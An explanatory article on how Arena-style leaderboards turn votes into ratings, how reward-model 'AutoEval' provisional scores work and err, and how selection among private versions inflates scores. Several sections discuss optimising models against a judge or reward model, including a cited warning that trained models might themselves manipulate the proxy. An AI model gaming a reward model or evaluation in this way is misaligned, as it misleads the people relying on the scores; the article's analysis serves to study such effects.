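# Goodhart's law in arena-style evaluation: provisional judge scores and the human votes that follow

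## What a provisional arena score is, and how Goodhart's law applies to it

A provisional arena score is a rating that a leaderboard gives to a newly released AI model before enough people have compared its answers with those of its rivals. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), the largest leaderboard of this kind, ranks models by the votes of visitors to its website, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Votes take days to accumulate. Since 30 July 2026 (the date in Arena's *Product Changelog*), the site has also offered a rating on the day of release, using a model trained on past votes to judge the comparisons instead of people. Arena says in its announcement, *Introducing AutoEval to the Arena leaderboards*, that this takes under an hour. It labels the score "AutoEval" until enough human votes have arrived, then updates it.

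A first-day rating is useful to anyone who has to choose a model that week. It also gives developers a reason to tune their models to the judging software. Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, is that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Here, the relationship that could break down is between the software's verdicts and the votes people cast later.

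### How votes become a rating

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes how the site of the same name collects votes. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, revealing the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can choose a winner, press "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until they can pick a winner. Each comparison is called a battle. The designers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because thousands of strangers would not apply a marking scale in the same way.

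A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the battles into a ranking. It gives each AI model a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Fitting the model means finding the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes as likely as possible. Only differences count, so the analyst can fix one model's strength at zero and measure the rest from there. Chiang and colleagues also weight each battle by the inverse of the probability with which the site drew that pair, which stops frequently drawn pairs from dominating the result. Leaderboards then stretch the strengths onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where a lead of D points corresponds to

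P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For example, in the late 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update from LMSYS, the research group that started the site, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 1217 and GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had one of 1112. With a 105-point lead, GPT-4-Turbo's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−105/400)), or about 0.647, so people should have preferred it in about 65 of 100 battles, leaving ties aside. A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 64%, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%. Neighbours on a leaderboard are often that close, so a ten-point error in a provisional score can reverse their order even though a single battle between them is nearly a coin toss.

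The Bradley–Terry model treats a model's strength as fixed. LMSYS adopted it in place of the running Elo system because most language models, unlike chess players, do not change between battles. The prompts and voters may still change, and a rating is always relative to a set of prompts, voters and opponents. In the same update, two versions of GPT-4 came out 49 points apart (1201 for the March 2023 version, 1152 for the June version), and LMSYS could not at first tell why. People may have preferred the older version, the visitors may have changed over the summer, or the older version may have gained from never meeting the newer rivals. LMSYS put the older version back on the site, and its performance looked robust after about 1,000 new votes.

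### Judges, reward models and post-training

A judge is any automatic system that decides battles in place of people. Some judges, called LLM judges, are general language models that receive the prompt and both answers and are asked which answer is better. The benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval used GPT-4 in this way from 2023. LLM judges have biases of their own. Arena reported on 30 September 2026 that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them.

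Arena's provisional scores are based on a reward model, a more specialised kind of judge that takes one prompt and one answer and returns a number. Arena trained it on millions of votes from past battles, adjusting it until the answers people chose tended to get higher numbers than those they rejected. To decide a battle, the reward model scores the two answers separately, and the difference between the numbers goes into the same S-shaped formula as above, with answers in place of models.

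Developers were using reward models in post-training before leaderboards adopted them. Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. In one common method, the developer trains a reward model on human preferences, has the language model write many answers, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models therefore serve both as training targets inside companies and as measuring instruments on leaderboards. If a developer's reward model and a leaderboard's judge learned from similar votes, they will probably share some mistakes, and the developer could then raise a provisional score without access to the leaderboard's judge.

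A gain of this kind can be real, because training on past preferences can produce outputs that people go on to prefer. On 2 October 2026 Arena described a system, trained on five million of its votes, that lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard.

### Two labels for early scores

Arena uses two easily confused labels for scores that are not yet final. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduces the older one, "preliminary", in its entry for 18 September 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules. A developer may place an unreleased model on the site under an anonymous label, and visitors vote on it in ordinary battles until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. If the developer then releases the model, the rating carries the "preliminary" tag until enough people have voted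 on the public version. Arena says it uses the tag because prompts and votes may shift after a launch. Developers may also test several variants before making one public, which raises a selection problem that needs separate treatment.

A preliminary score is based entirely on human votes. A score with the AutoEval label of July 2026 is based on the reward model's judgments of the new model's answers, which Arena combines with human votes on the other models. Either kind of score can fall after release because the voters or their prompts changed, or because the model did well in the early battles by chance. An AutoEval score can also fall because the reward model misjudged what people like. From here on, "provisional score" means only the kind that relies on a model as judge.

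### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, formulated the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His own account of it was reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

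Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, so they may overlook manipulation. Leaderboard operators face a similar temptation, since after publishing a provisional score they would like the votes to confirm it.

Goodhart's offhand remark does not explain why the regularity collapses, or how far. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, using G for the goal and M for its measurable proxy. For a provisional score, M is the judge's rating of a model and G is the rating that people's votes will later give it. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match Goodhart's original remark exactly. Several of the mechanisms often operate together.

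*Regressional* Goodhart can occur even when nobody games the score. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, picking the models with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky errors, so the winners' true values will on average be lower than their scores. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the errors average zero, a model's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true ratings and e is that of the judge's errors. For illustration, if s is 30 points and e is 15, the factor is 900/1125, or 0.8, so a model that the judge scores 60 points above the average has an expected true lead of 48 points. The top-scoring model is still the best bet, but its score is too high. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the one effect that no proxy can avoid unless it measures the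 goal exactly.

How harmful such errors are depends on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are much more common, and the highest values of the proxy go with lower values of the goal. Arena ratings have some protection against this because a judge's verdict in one battle can count for at most one full win, so an extreme score for one answer hardly moves a rating. That protection fails if the same flaw appears in nearly every answer a model writes.

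*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A reward model is trained on battles between past models, in which the loser often made a plain blunder. Arena notes that as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and the remaining differences are subtler. A judge that has mostly learned to recognise blunders may therefore have little basis for choosing between two very strong models. More votes on past models would not fix this, because the evidence has to come from battles between the new ones.

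Both of these mechanisms can occur when someone only selects from what already exists. *Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene to raise the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers are better and also tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A developer who trains against that reward model then gets longer answers that are no more informative.

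In the *adversarial* variant, a second party has different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly legendary, of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and found that people had started to breed them. A leaderboard's operator wants to learn which model people prefer, whereas a developer wants a high rank. Suppose that hardly any answers in the past votes ended with a summary table, and that the judge scores such tables highly. A developer who discovers this can add a table to every answer. Doing so takes an incentive and some searching, but no malice. If the developer honestly thought the reward model was a good guide to votes, the same training run may be causal Goodhart from the developer's side and adversarial Goodhart from the operator's side.

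Gao, Schulman and Hilton use "adversarial" more narrowly, for cases where the trained model itself manipulates the proxy. They did not expect this from the models in their experiments and warned against extrapolating their results to systems capable of it.

These distinctions are useful to anyone who runs or audits a provisional score. An operator who knows the size of the judge's errors can subtract the regressional part in advance, but can't do the same for the causal and adversarial parts, because those depend on how hard developers try to raise the score and which ways of raising it they find.

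### The judge, the votes and the quality of the answers

So far the goal has been the later human rating, but that rating is itself a proxy for the quality of the answers. People who consult a leaderboard usually want to know how good the answers are, meaning whether they are correct, complete and usable for the person who asked. The judge's score is a proxy for the human rating, so it is two steps removed from quality.

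There is a respectable case for trusting the votes. Chiang and colleagues note that for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard or even impossible to establish, so a benchmark with an answer key cannot cover them. They also report that their visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. For a poem or a picture, one can argue that quality is simply what people prefer.

Arena's own corrections show where the votes fall short. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, because they had voted arbitrarily rather than on the quality of the responses. In May 2026 it reported two biases in battles that it had inserted into ordinary chat sessions. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to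 account for both biases. On 14 July 2026 it launched a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as preference, which implies that preference alone does not capture accuracy.

A judge can inherit only some of these defects. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot reproduce the bias towards the left-hand side, because it has no information about position. It can, however, inherit biases about the text itself. If voters reward a confident tone whether or not the claims are true, a reward model trained on their votes will tend to reward it too, and the more accurately it predicts votes, the more closely it will reproduce this bias. Close agreement between judge and voters is therefore no evidence that either picked the better answer. Disagreement does not prove the judge wrong about quality either, since the judge may have scored the correct answer higher while the voter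 chose the more charming one. That disagreement still counts as an error in a provisional score, because the score is meant to predict votes.

The supporting evidence also dates from before the pressure Goodhart described had built up. Chiang and colleagues used votes collected up to January 2024. Arena's published comparison of AutoEval scores with human ratings, which shows a close match, covers models released between the end of April 2026 and the launch of the label in July, so their developers could not yet have been aiming at a public AutoEval score. Only measurements on later models can show whether these two regularities have held.

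Fresh votes can provide such measurements for the step from judge to human rating, but not for the step from human rating to quality, because a voter who cannot spot a false claim on release day will usually be no better at spotting it a month later. Checking that second step requires evidence from outside the arena, such as fact-checks, expert grading or, for code, running the program.

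## Computing a provisional score and checking its accuracy

Arena computes an AutoEval score by replaying battles from its website, with the new model standing in for one of the two original contestants. The procedure has four steps:

1. The software samples prompts from live battles, each with an answer that an existing model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and the difference becomes a soft vote, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a voter would be to choose the new model's answer.
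4. The rating software combines these soft votes with the human votes on the other models and fits the ratings in the usual way.

Ordinary votes are hard, in the sense that a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. A soft vote of 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a win and three-tenths of a loss. With r for the new answer's reward score and q for the existing answer's, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

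soft vote = 1 / (1 + e^(q − r))

Here are three battles with invented reward scores:

| Battle | New model's answer (r) | Opponent's answer (q) | Difference | Soft vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | +1.2 | 0.769 |

The soft votes average 0.612, so the new model has a soft win rate of 61.2%. If the three opponents all have the same rating, this win rate puts the new model 400 × log10(0.612/0.388), or about 79 points, above them. Hard votes would have recorded two wins and a loss, which is a win rate of 66.7% and a lead of 120 points. The lead is larger with hard votes because they count the new model's modest wins in battles 1 and 3 as complete victories.

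Opponents usually have different ratings, so the fit finds the rating at which the new model's expected wins add up to the soft votes it received. Suppose the three opponents are rated 1500, 1460 and 1420. In one battle against each, a model rated 1540 would have expected wins of 0.557, 0.613 and 0.666. These add up to 1.84, the same total as in the table, so the new model's rating is 1540. Because the opponents' ratings come from human votes, readers can compare this rating with those on the main leaderboard.

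A usable score needs far more than three battles. Arena's announcement does not give the number used, which an auditor would need to calculate the sampling error.

Replaying old prompts lets the operator choose the mix of questions. Arena presents this as an advantage because it can aim an evaluation at a particular domain. However, a provisional score could then rest on a different mix of prompts from the later human rating. Live visitors can also respond to a disappointing answer with a follow-up question and vote on the whole exchange. Arena acknowledges that votes on longer conversations are hard to interpret, since a vote may reflect something several turns earlier.

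### Arena's own test

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score the models released after that date. The rank correlation between these scores and the ratings from live votes exceeded 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the live ratings. In a test on more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their live ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable, because their confidence intervals overlap even with human votes.

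Testing on later models was the right design, because a reward model trained on votes about a model has an unfair advantage in predicting that model's rating. The votes had also changed somewhat. On 12 May 2026, Arena began to count battles inserted into ordinary chats, which brought in longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. If the close match held through that change, the method works despite at least a moderate shift in what people ask.

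The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree, is less impressive than it looks because swapping neighbours barely lowers it. If the first of 40 models is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on to the bottom, every model is in the wrong place, but the correlation with the original order is still 0.996. Evaluations with no connection to votes can also score highly. Auto-Arena, an automated leaderboard on which language models also do the judging, published a comparison in which the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 94.5% for its own ratings and 90.1% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

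Accuracy on pairs of models is a more demanding test, although it depends on how far apart the models are. On Arena's overall leaderboard for 5–11 October 2026, the models in second to tenth place all had ratings between 1494 and 1507. Of the 36 pairs these nine models form, only two were more than 10 points apart, the range in which Arena reports over 90% accuracy. Another 18 pairs were within 5 points, and the remaining 16 were in between, where Arena's announcement gives no accuracy figure. The leader was 18 points ahead of second place, so the published test is better evidence that AutoEval can identify such a leader than that it can order the models behind it. On its main leaderboards, Arena handles close ratings by publishing a rank spread, the best and worst rank a model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals.

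The human ratings in the test also contain errors. On the October coding leaderboard, a model with 911 votes had an interval of ±20 points, while a model with 79,415 votes on the overall leaderboard had one of ±3. A provisional score can fall inside the wider interval much more easily, so an auditor should ask how many votes each test model had.

Arena reported all of these figures itself, and it earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. That is a reason to want an outside check, though not evidence that the figures are wrong. No outside check appears to have been published by late October 2026, and Arena's changelog lists no revision of AutoEval up to 26 October. Outsiders can examine the ordinary leaderboard because Arena has released its rating code and a fraction of its data. To repeat the AutoEval test, they would also need the reward model or its verdicts,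 and the announcement includes neither.

Arena also reports that its text reward model predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models did as LLM judges, though it does not state the accuracy itself. It reports that its image reward model, trained on over 3 million preference pairs, scored more than 9 points higher than comparable models on MMRB2, a benchmark from Meta. Both results concern individual comparisons between answers, so they don't show how accurately the resulting ratings place a new model.

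### Eight judges, 55 models and many wrong verdicts

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on ratings of this kind. It uses LLM judges, so its numbers do not apply directly to Arena's reward model, but the rating procedure is similar, and the code and judges' scores are public.

Kargi and Salinas took about 25,000 battles per judge from a public set of Arena votes covering 55 models. Eight open-weight language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers. Each judge marked both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the average difference in marks decided the battle. Because LLM judges tend to favour the answer they read first, every judge marked each pair in both orders. The researchers then treated each of the 55 models in turn as if it were new, rated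 it using only the judge's verdicts, and compared that rating with the one from human votes.

The judges often disagreed with voters on single battles. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 71.9–77.5% of the time, depending on the judge. With ties included, agreement fell to 43.8–48.5%, largely because people declared a tie in about 40% of battles and the judges used a different threshold for ties. Yet the rank correlation between the judges' ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.868 to 0.976.

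Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, checked whether judges contradicted themselves, for example by changing their verdict when the answers swapped places. Even the best judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Individual votes are therefore noisy, and no judge could match all of them.

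### Why rankings can survive errors on single battles

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, and a judge agrees with the voter in 75% of battles, with random errors. The judge chooses A when the voter chose A and the judge is right, or when the voter chose B and the judge is wrong, which happens in 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55 of battles. One verdict is very weak evidence of which model is better, but over many battles the random errors average out and A's small advantage becomes visible.

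Now suppose B writes every answer in a style the judge overrates, which lowers A's expected win rate by another 8 percentage points, to 47%. The table gives the approximate chance that the judge ranks A above B, which is the order voters would choose.

| Battles judged | Random errors only | With a shared error in B's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 47% |
| 100 | 84% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3% |

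More battles reduce the effect of random errors, but an error that affects nearly all of one model's answers does not average out, and a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. The bootstrap, the usual way to estimate a rating's uncertainty, does not detect such an error. It draws many random samples from the same battles, refits the rating each time and measures how much the results vary. Every sample contains the shared error, so the variation stays small.

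Adding judges has a similar limit. When Kargi and Salinas combined the eight judges by taking the most common verdict in each battle, the rank correlation rose from an average of 0.936 for single judges to 0.958, but the average error in the ratings grew from 47.6 to 56.0 points. The judges' individual mistakes partly cancelled out, which improved the order, but the judges also shared a distortion that this method could not remove.

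### The stretched scale and the correction

The judges' common error was to spread the models' ratings too far apart. With hard votes, their ratings were off by an average of 45.9 points. On average, they were 61 points too low for the weakest quarter of models, 12 too low for the second quarter, 36 too high for the third and 40 too high for the strongest. All eight judges showed this trend. Random errors would have pulled the ratings closer together, as in the calculation above, where they reduced A's win rate from 60% to 55% and its lead from 70 points to 35. The judges must therefore have sided with stronger models more consistently than voters did.

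Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to hard votes, which discard the margin of victory. A win by 9 marks to 8 counts as much as one by 8 to 2, although the judges were far less reliable in close battles. They agreed with voters only 53% of the time when the marks were nearly equal, against 85% when they differed by more than 4. The proposed correction is to use soft votes:

soft vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

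Here s is the difference in marks, and β controls how quickly confidence rises with s. The researchers fitted β to human votes from battles that did not involve the model under test. The fitted values ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. At β = 0.5, the 9–8 win becomes a vote of 0.62 and the 8–2 win becomes a vote of 0.95. Fitting β calibrates the judge, so people should choose the predicted answer in about 70% of the battles where the judge assigns it a 70% chance.

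The calibrated soft votes cut the average rating error from 45.9 points to 17.9, and the error fell for all eight judges. The order of the models barely changed. The errors were now +12, +8, +4 and −24 points for the four quarters of the models, from weakest to strongest, so the correction had slightly overshot. The corrected ratings put the strongest models too low, which matters for first-day scores because a leaderboard's readers care most about those models.

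The explanation based on close battles may be incomplete, because a cruder correction worked about as well. Kargi and Salinas tried replacing every win with 0.75 and every loss with 0.25, whatever the margin. The average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the calibrated soft votes in the same comparison. The crude method had an advantage, because they chose 0.75 after seeing which value worked best, which nobody can do for a model that has no votes yet. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain came from shrinking the scale, and less from accounting for which battles were close.

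Soft votes can also hide how poorly a judge predicts human votes. On ComparIA, a French-language set of votes, the marks of two Qwen judges predicted people's choices poorly. The fitted β fell to about 0.13, which pushed nearly all soft votes towards one half and squeezed the ratings together. The average error fell, as it had elsewhere, but the rank correlation dropped from 0.845 to 0.660 for one judge and from 0.808 to 0.577 for the other. An operator who checked only the average error would have concluded that the ratings had improved.

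AutoEval already uses soft votes, and its reward model was trained directly on human votes, so its scores may need little further adjustment. This is easy to check once people have voted, by sorting recent battles into groups according to the soft vote for one answer and comparing each group's average soft vote with the share of people who chose that answer. Even if the two match, the soft votes could still be consistently wrong for one new model, because each group mixes battles from many models.

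### Intervals for a new model

An average error of 17.9 points does not tell a reader how far a particular score may be off. Kargi and Salinas therefore put an interval around each score by a method called split conformal prediction, which uses the errors on past models as a guide to the next. It requires a set of calibration models that have both a judge rating and a human rating. For each of these models, the operator divides the size of the error by the bootstrap uncertainty of the judge rating. The operator sorts the resulting ratios and picks one near the top, called q. The interval for a new model is then

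judge rating ± q × (bootstrap uncertainty of the new model)

For a 90% interval with 27 calibration models, the number used in the study, q is the 26th smallest ratio. If the new model is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 28 places in the combined order, so it has a 26/28, or 93%, chance of being among the lowest 26. The errors don't need to be normally distributed. For example, if q is 5 and the bootstrap uncertainty is 8 points, a model with a judge rating of 1480 gets an interval from 1440 to 1520.

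The intervals were tested on the 28 remaining models, and the test was repeated with five random splits. Hard votes gave median widths of 132 to 261 points, depending on the judge, while soft votes reduced this to 74 to 143 points. The soft-vote intervals contained the human rating 92.1–96.4% of the time, slightly above the 90% target.

Even the narrowest of these intervals is wide compared with the gaps between scores on a current leaderboard. In Arena's October ranking, only 47 points separated first place from 27th, so a provisional score with an interval of 74 points could show roughly where a model falls in the table but not its rank. Arena's results imply much smaller errors for AutoEval, perhaps because its reward model was trained on millions of votes from the same site. Arena describes the scores as "calibrated", but its announcement gives no method for computing an interval for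 an individual score. With more than 40 test models, Arena has enough data to compute one.

### Exchangeability and training against the judge

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which here means that shuffling the new model among the calibration models would not change the statistics of their ratios. The judge has to err on the new model in the same way as on the calibration models, but the new model doesn't have to be equally strong.

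Kargi and Salinas tested how well this holds when the models and votes change. They applied the q from the first set of Arena votes to a set with newer models and to the French votes. The intervals should have contained the human rating 90% of the time, but did so only 71.2% of the time for the newer models and 82.4% for the French votes. When they recomputed q from human ratings in the new sets, coverage rose to 94.0% and 94.6%. The value of β transferred with hardly any loss, so a judge can stay calibrated on single battles while its intervals for whole models become too narrow.

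A second test was closer to what a leaderboard does. For each of three cutoff dates in May 2025, the researchers calibrated on the models that had appeared before it and scored those that came later. Soft-vote intervals covered 93.0% of the later models on average, with a median width of 129 points. The result is encouraging for ordinary releases over a short period, but none of these models' developers were optimizing for the judge under test.

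Optimising against the judge breaks exchangeability in a more targeted way than the passage of time does. The judge overrates some calibration models and underrates others, for reasons unrelated to its own scores. A developer who keeps whatever raises the judge's score will collect only errors in the model's favour. Suppose a model starts with a judge rating and a human rating of 1480, and the half-width of the interval is 40 points. Training against the judge, or against a reward model with similar flaws, raises the judge rating to 1540 and the human rating to 1490. The interval now runs from 1500 to 1580 and misses the human rating, even though the model did improve. The bootstrap uncertainty need not have grown, because the inflation is spread over all the model's answers.

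Recalibrating on recent models only partly helps. If most developers optimise against the judge to a similar degree, their models' scores will be similarly inflated, so q will rise and the intervals will widen enough to cover the next model of the same kind. But the operator must first wait for votes on the optimised models, and a model optimised harder than the rest can still fall outside its interval. Kargi and Salinas list a change in post-training among the things that can invalidate the guarantee.

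The coverage guarantee is also an average over models. A 90% interval may miss one model in ten, and the method does not ensure that those misses are spread evenly across developers. The intervals could cover every model whose developer ignored the judge, miss most of the models tuned against it, and still meet the 90% target if tuned models were rare. An operator who reports coverage should therefore break it down by developer and, if the information is available, by whether the developer trained on arena votes or on a similar reward model.

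## Allowing for selection among versions and for access to arena data

A developer can get an inflated provisional score without training against the judge. Developers usually finish post-training with several versions of a model, which differ in their data, settings or random seed. If a developer scores all of them and releases the one that scores highest, that score will on average be too high, because versions with scoring errors in their favour are more likely to come first.

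### The best of twenty versions

Suppose, as in the earlier account of regressional Goodhart, that a version's score equals its true strength (the rating that people's votes would eventually give it) plus an independent error. Strengths and errors are normally distributed with standard deviations s and e, and the errors average zero. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, c standard deviations above the mean, where c depends only on N. The winner's expected lead over the average version is therefore

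expected lead = c × √(s² + e²)

As before, only the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. The rest is inflation:

expected inflation = c × e² / √(s² + e²)

For 20 versions, c is 1.87. If the true strengths and the errors both have a spread of 10 points, the scores have a spread of √200, or 14.1, and the winner scores about 26 points above the average version. About 13 of those points come from true strength. The table gives results for other numbers of versions with the same spreads.

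| Versions tested | c | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 46 | 23 | 23 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, and the size of the errors usually matters more. With an error spread of 20 points instead of 10, the best of 20 versions would score 42 points above the average, but only 8 of those points would be real.

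Selection also does some good here. In the main example, users get a model that is 13 points stronger than the average version, and the developer has done nothing dishonest. But the published score overstates the model's strength. Readers can correct it by shrinking the winner's lead over the average version, but only if they know the scores of all the versions. In the example, the versions average 1484 and the winner scores 1510, so halving that lead gives an expected true strength of 1497.

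### Luck in the sample and bias in the judge

The error in a provisional score has two parts. One is sampling luck, since the prompts and opposing answers may happen to suit one version. The other is the judge's bias, a consistent tendency to rate a version higher or lower than voters would, perhaps because that version uses more headings than the others.

Suppose luck has a spread of 6 points and bias a spread of 8, which together give the error spread of 10 (36 + 64 = 100). The winner's expected lead of 26.4 points then consists of 13.2 points of strength, 8.4 of bias and 4.8 of luck. If the operator draws new prompts and runs the same judge again, the luck averages out and the expected lead falls to 21.6 points. More runs do not remove the bias, and only human votes can bring the expected lead down to 13.2 points.

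A developer can also select among versions using human votes, as happens in private testing on Arena. No judge takes part, so the inflation comes from luck in the vote sample, and fresh votes remove it. If the operator keeps the old votes in the fit, half of the inflation remains when there are as many fresh votes as old ones. (Organised vote manipulation is a separate problem, which fresh votes may not solve.)

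These calculations cover only differences between versions. If the judge overrates everything a company makes by 15 points, those points are added to the calculated effect, however many versions the company tested.

### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that a few large companies were benefiting from this kind of selection on Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this interest. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of their recommendations but disputed most of their central claims.

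The study covers about two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. It draws on battle records that Arena had published or shared with Cohere, leaderboard snapshots from January 2024 to April 2025, and prompts that Cohere's own models received. None of these sources showed which unreleased models other companies were testing. To find out, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them.

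From the answers, the researchers attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's versions appeared shortly before it released Llama 4, and a smaller collection from Arena's image-understanding leaderboard added another 16 Meta versions. Some attributions are less secure than others. The model labelled "kronus", which was assigned to Meta, identified itself 73 times, while "unicorn-engine-4" did so once. Models can also misidentify themselves. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt on to another model, mostly introduced themselves as ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues assigned those to Arena and warn that other attributions may be wrong. In its reply, Arena does not contest the count of 27. In the abstract for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta and refers to "one provider" whose public model reached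 second place.

Selection was probably not the only reason for that model's high rating. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the tested Llama 4 model as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's public version later received a lower rating.

Singh and colleagues estimated how much selection can add by simulating a family of versions with an average rating of 1200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single version would have. (A summary box in the May 2025 revision still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, which conflicts with the main text.) Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as fresh votes came in.

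The 11-point estimate covers only luck in the vote sample. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind Arena's reply, describes a simulation of identical submissions, whose scores can differ only by luck. The simulation involved no judge, so the estimate doesn't show how far selection could inflate an AutoEval score. The 50-point figure, by contrast, includes real differences in strength. Arena's note argues that these differences are not a problem, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

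An appendix by Singh and colleagues can be used to separate luck from strength. After n votes in evenly matched battles, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical versions therefore has an expected gain of 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points, which is near Arena's figure of 11. The appendix gives 17.7 because it uses an upper bound in place of 2.25. If the versions' true strengths also vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 should score about 47 points above the average, and about 43 of those points would reflect a real difference in strength.

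Arena is therefore right that most of such a lead would reflect a better model, but its conclusion that the rest is negligible is harder to accept. Second and tenth place on Arena's October leaderboard were only 13 points apart, so an 11-point error could move a model past several competitors until enough fresh votes arrived.

Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company allowed to publish only the better result could have used the noise to gain four places. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B were further apart, at 1059 and 1097. If the published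 intervals are the usual 95%, this difference is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

### Who could test, and under what rules

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many versions as an "unstated policy" for selected companies, and found no academic group using it. Arena replied that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested privately before and submitted its versions for their experiments.

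Under the LMSYS (2024) policy, developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that they could test several versions of a model, which suggests that the old wording was unclear on this. The equal right to test several versions may have been of little use to a small laboratory that didn't know about it.

The researchers asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy in October 2026 allows several versions "subject to our system's constraints". Arena still shares the results privately and lets developers withdraw a version during testing.

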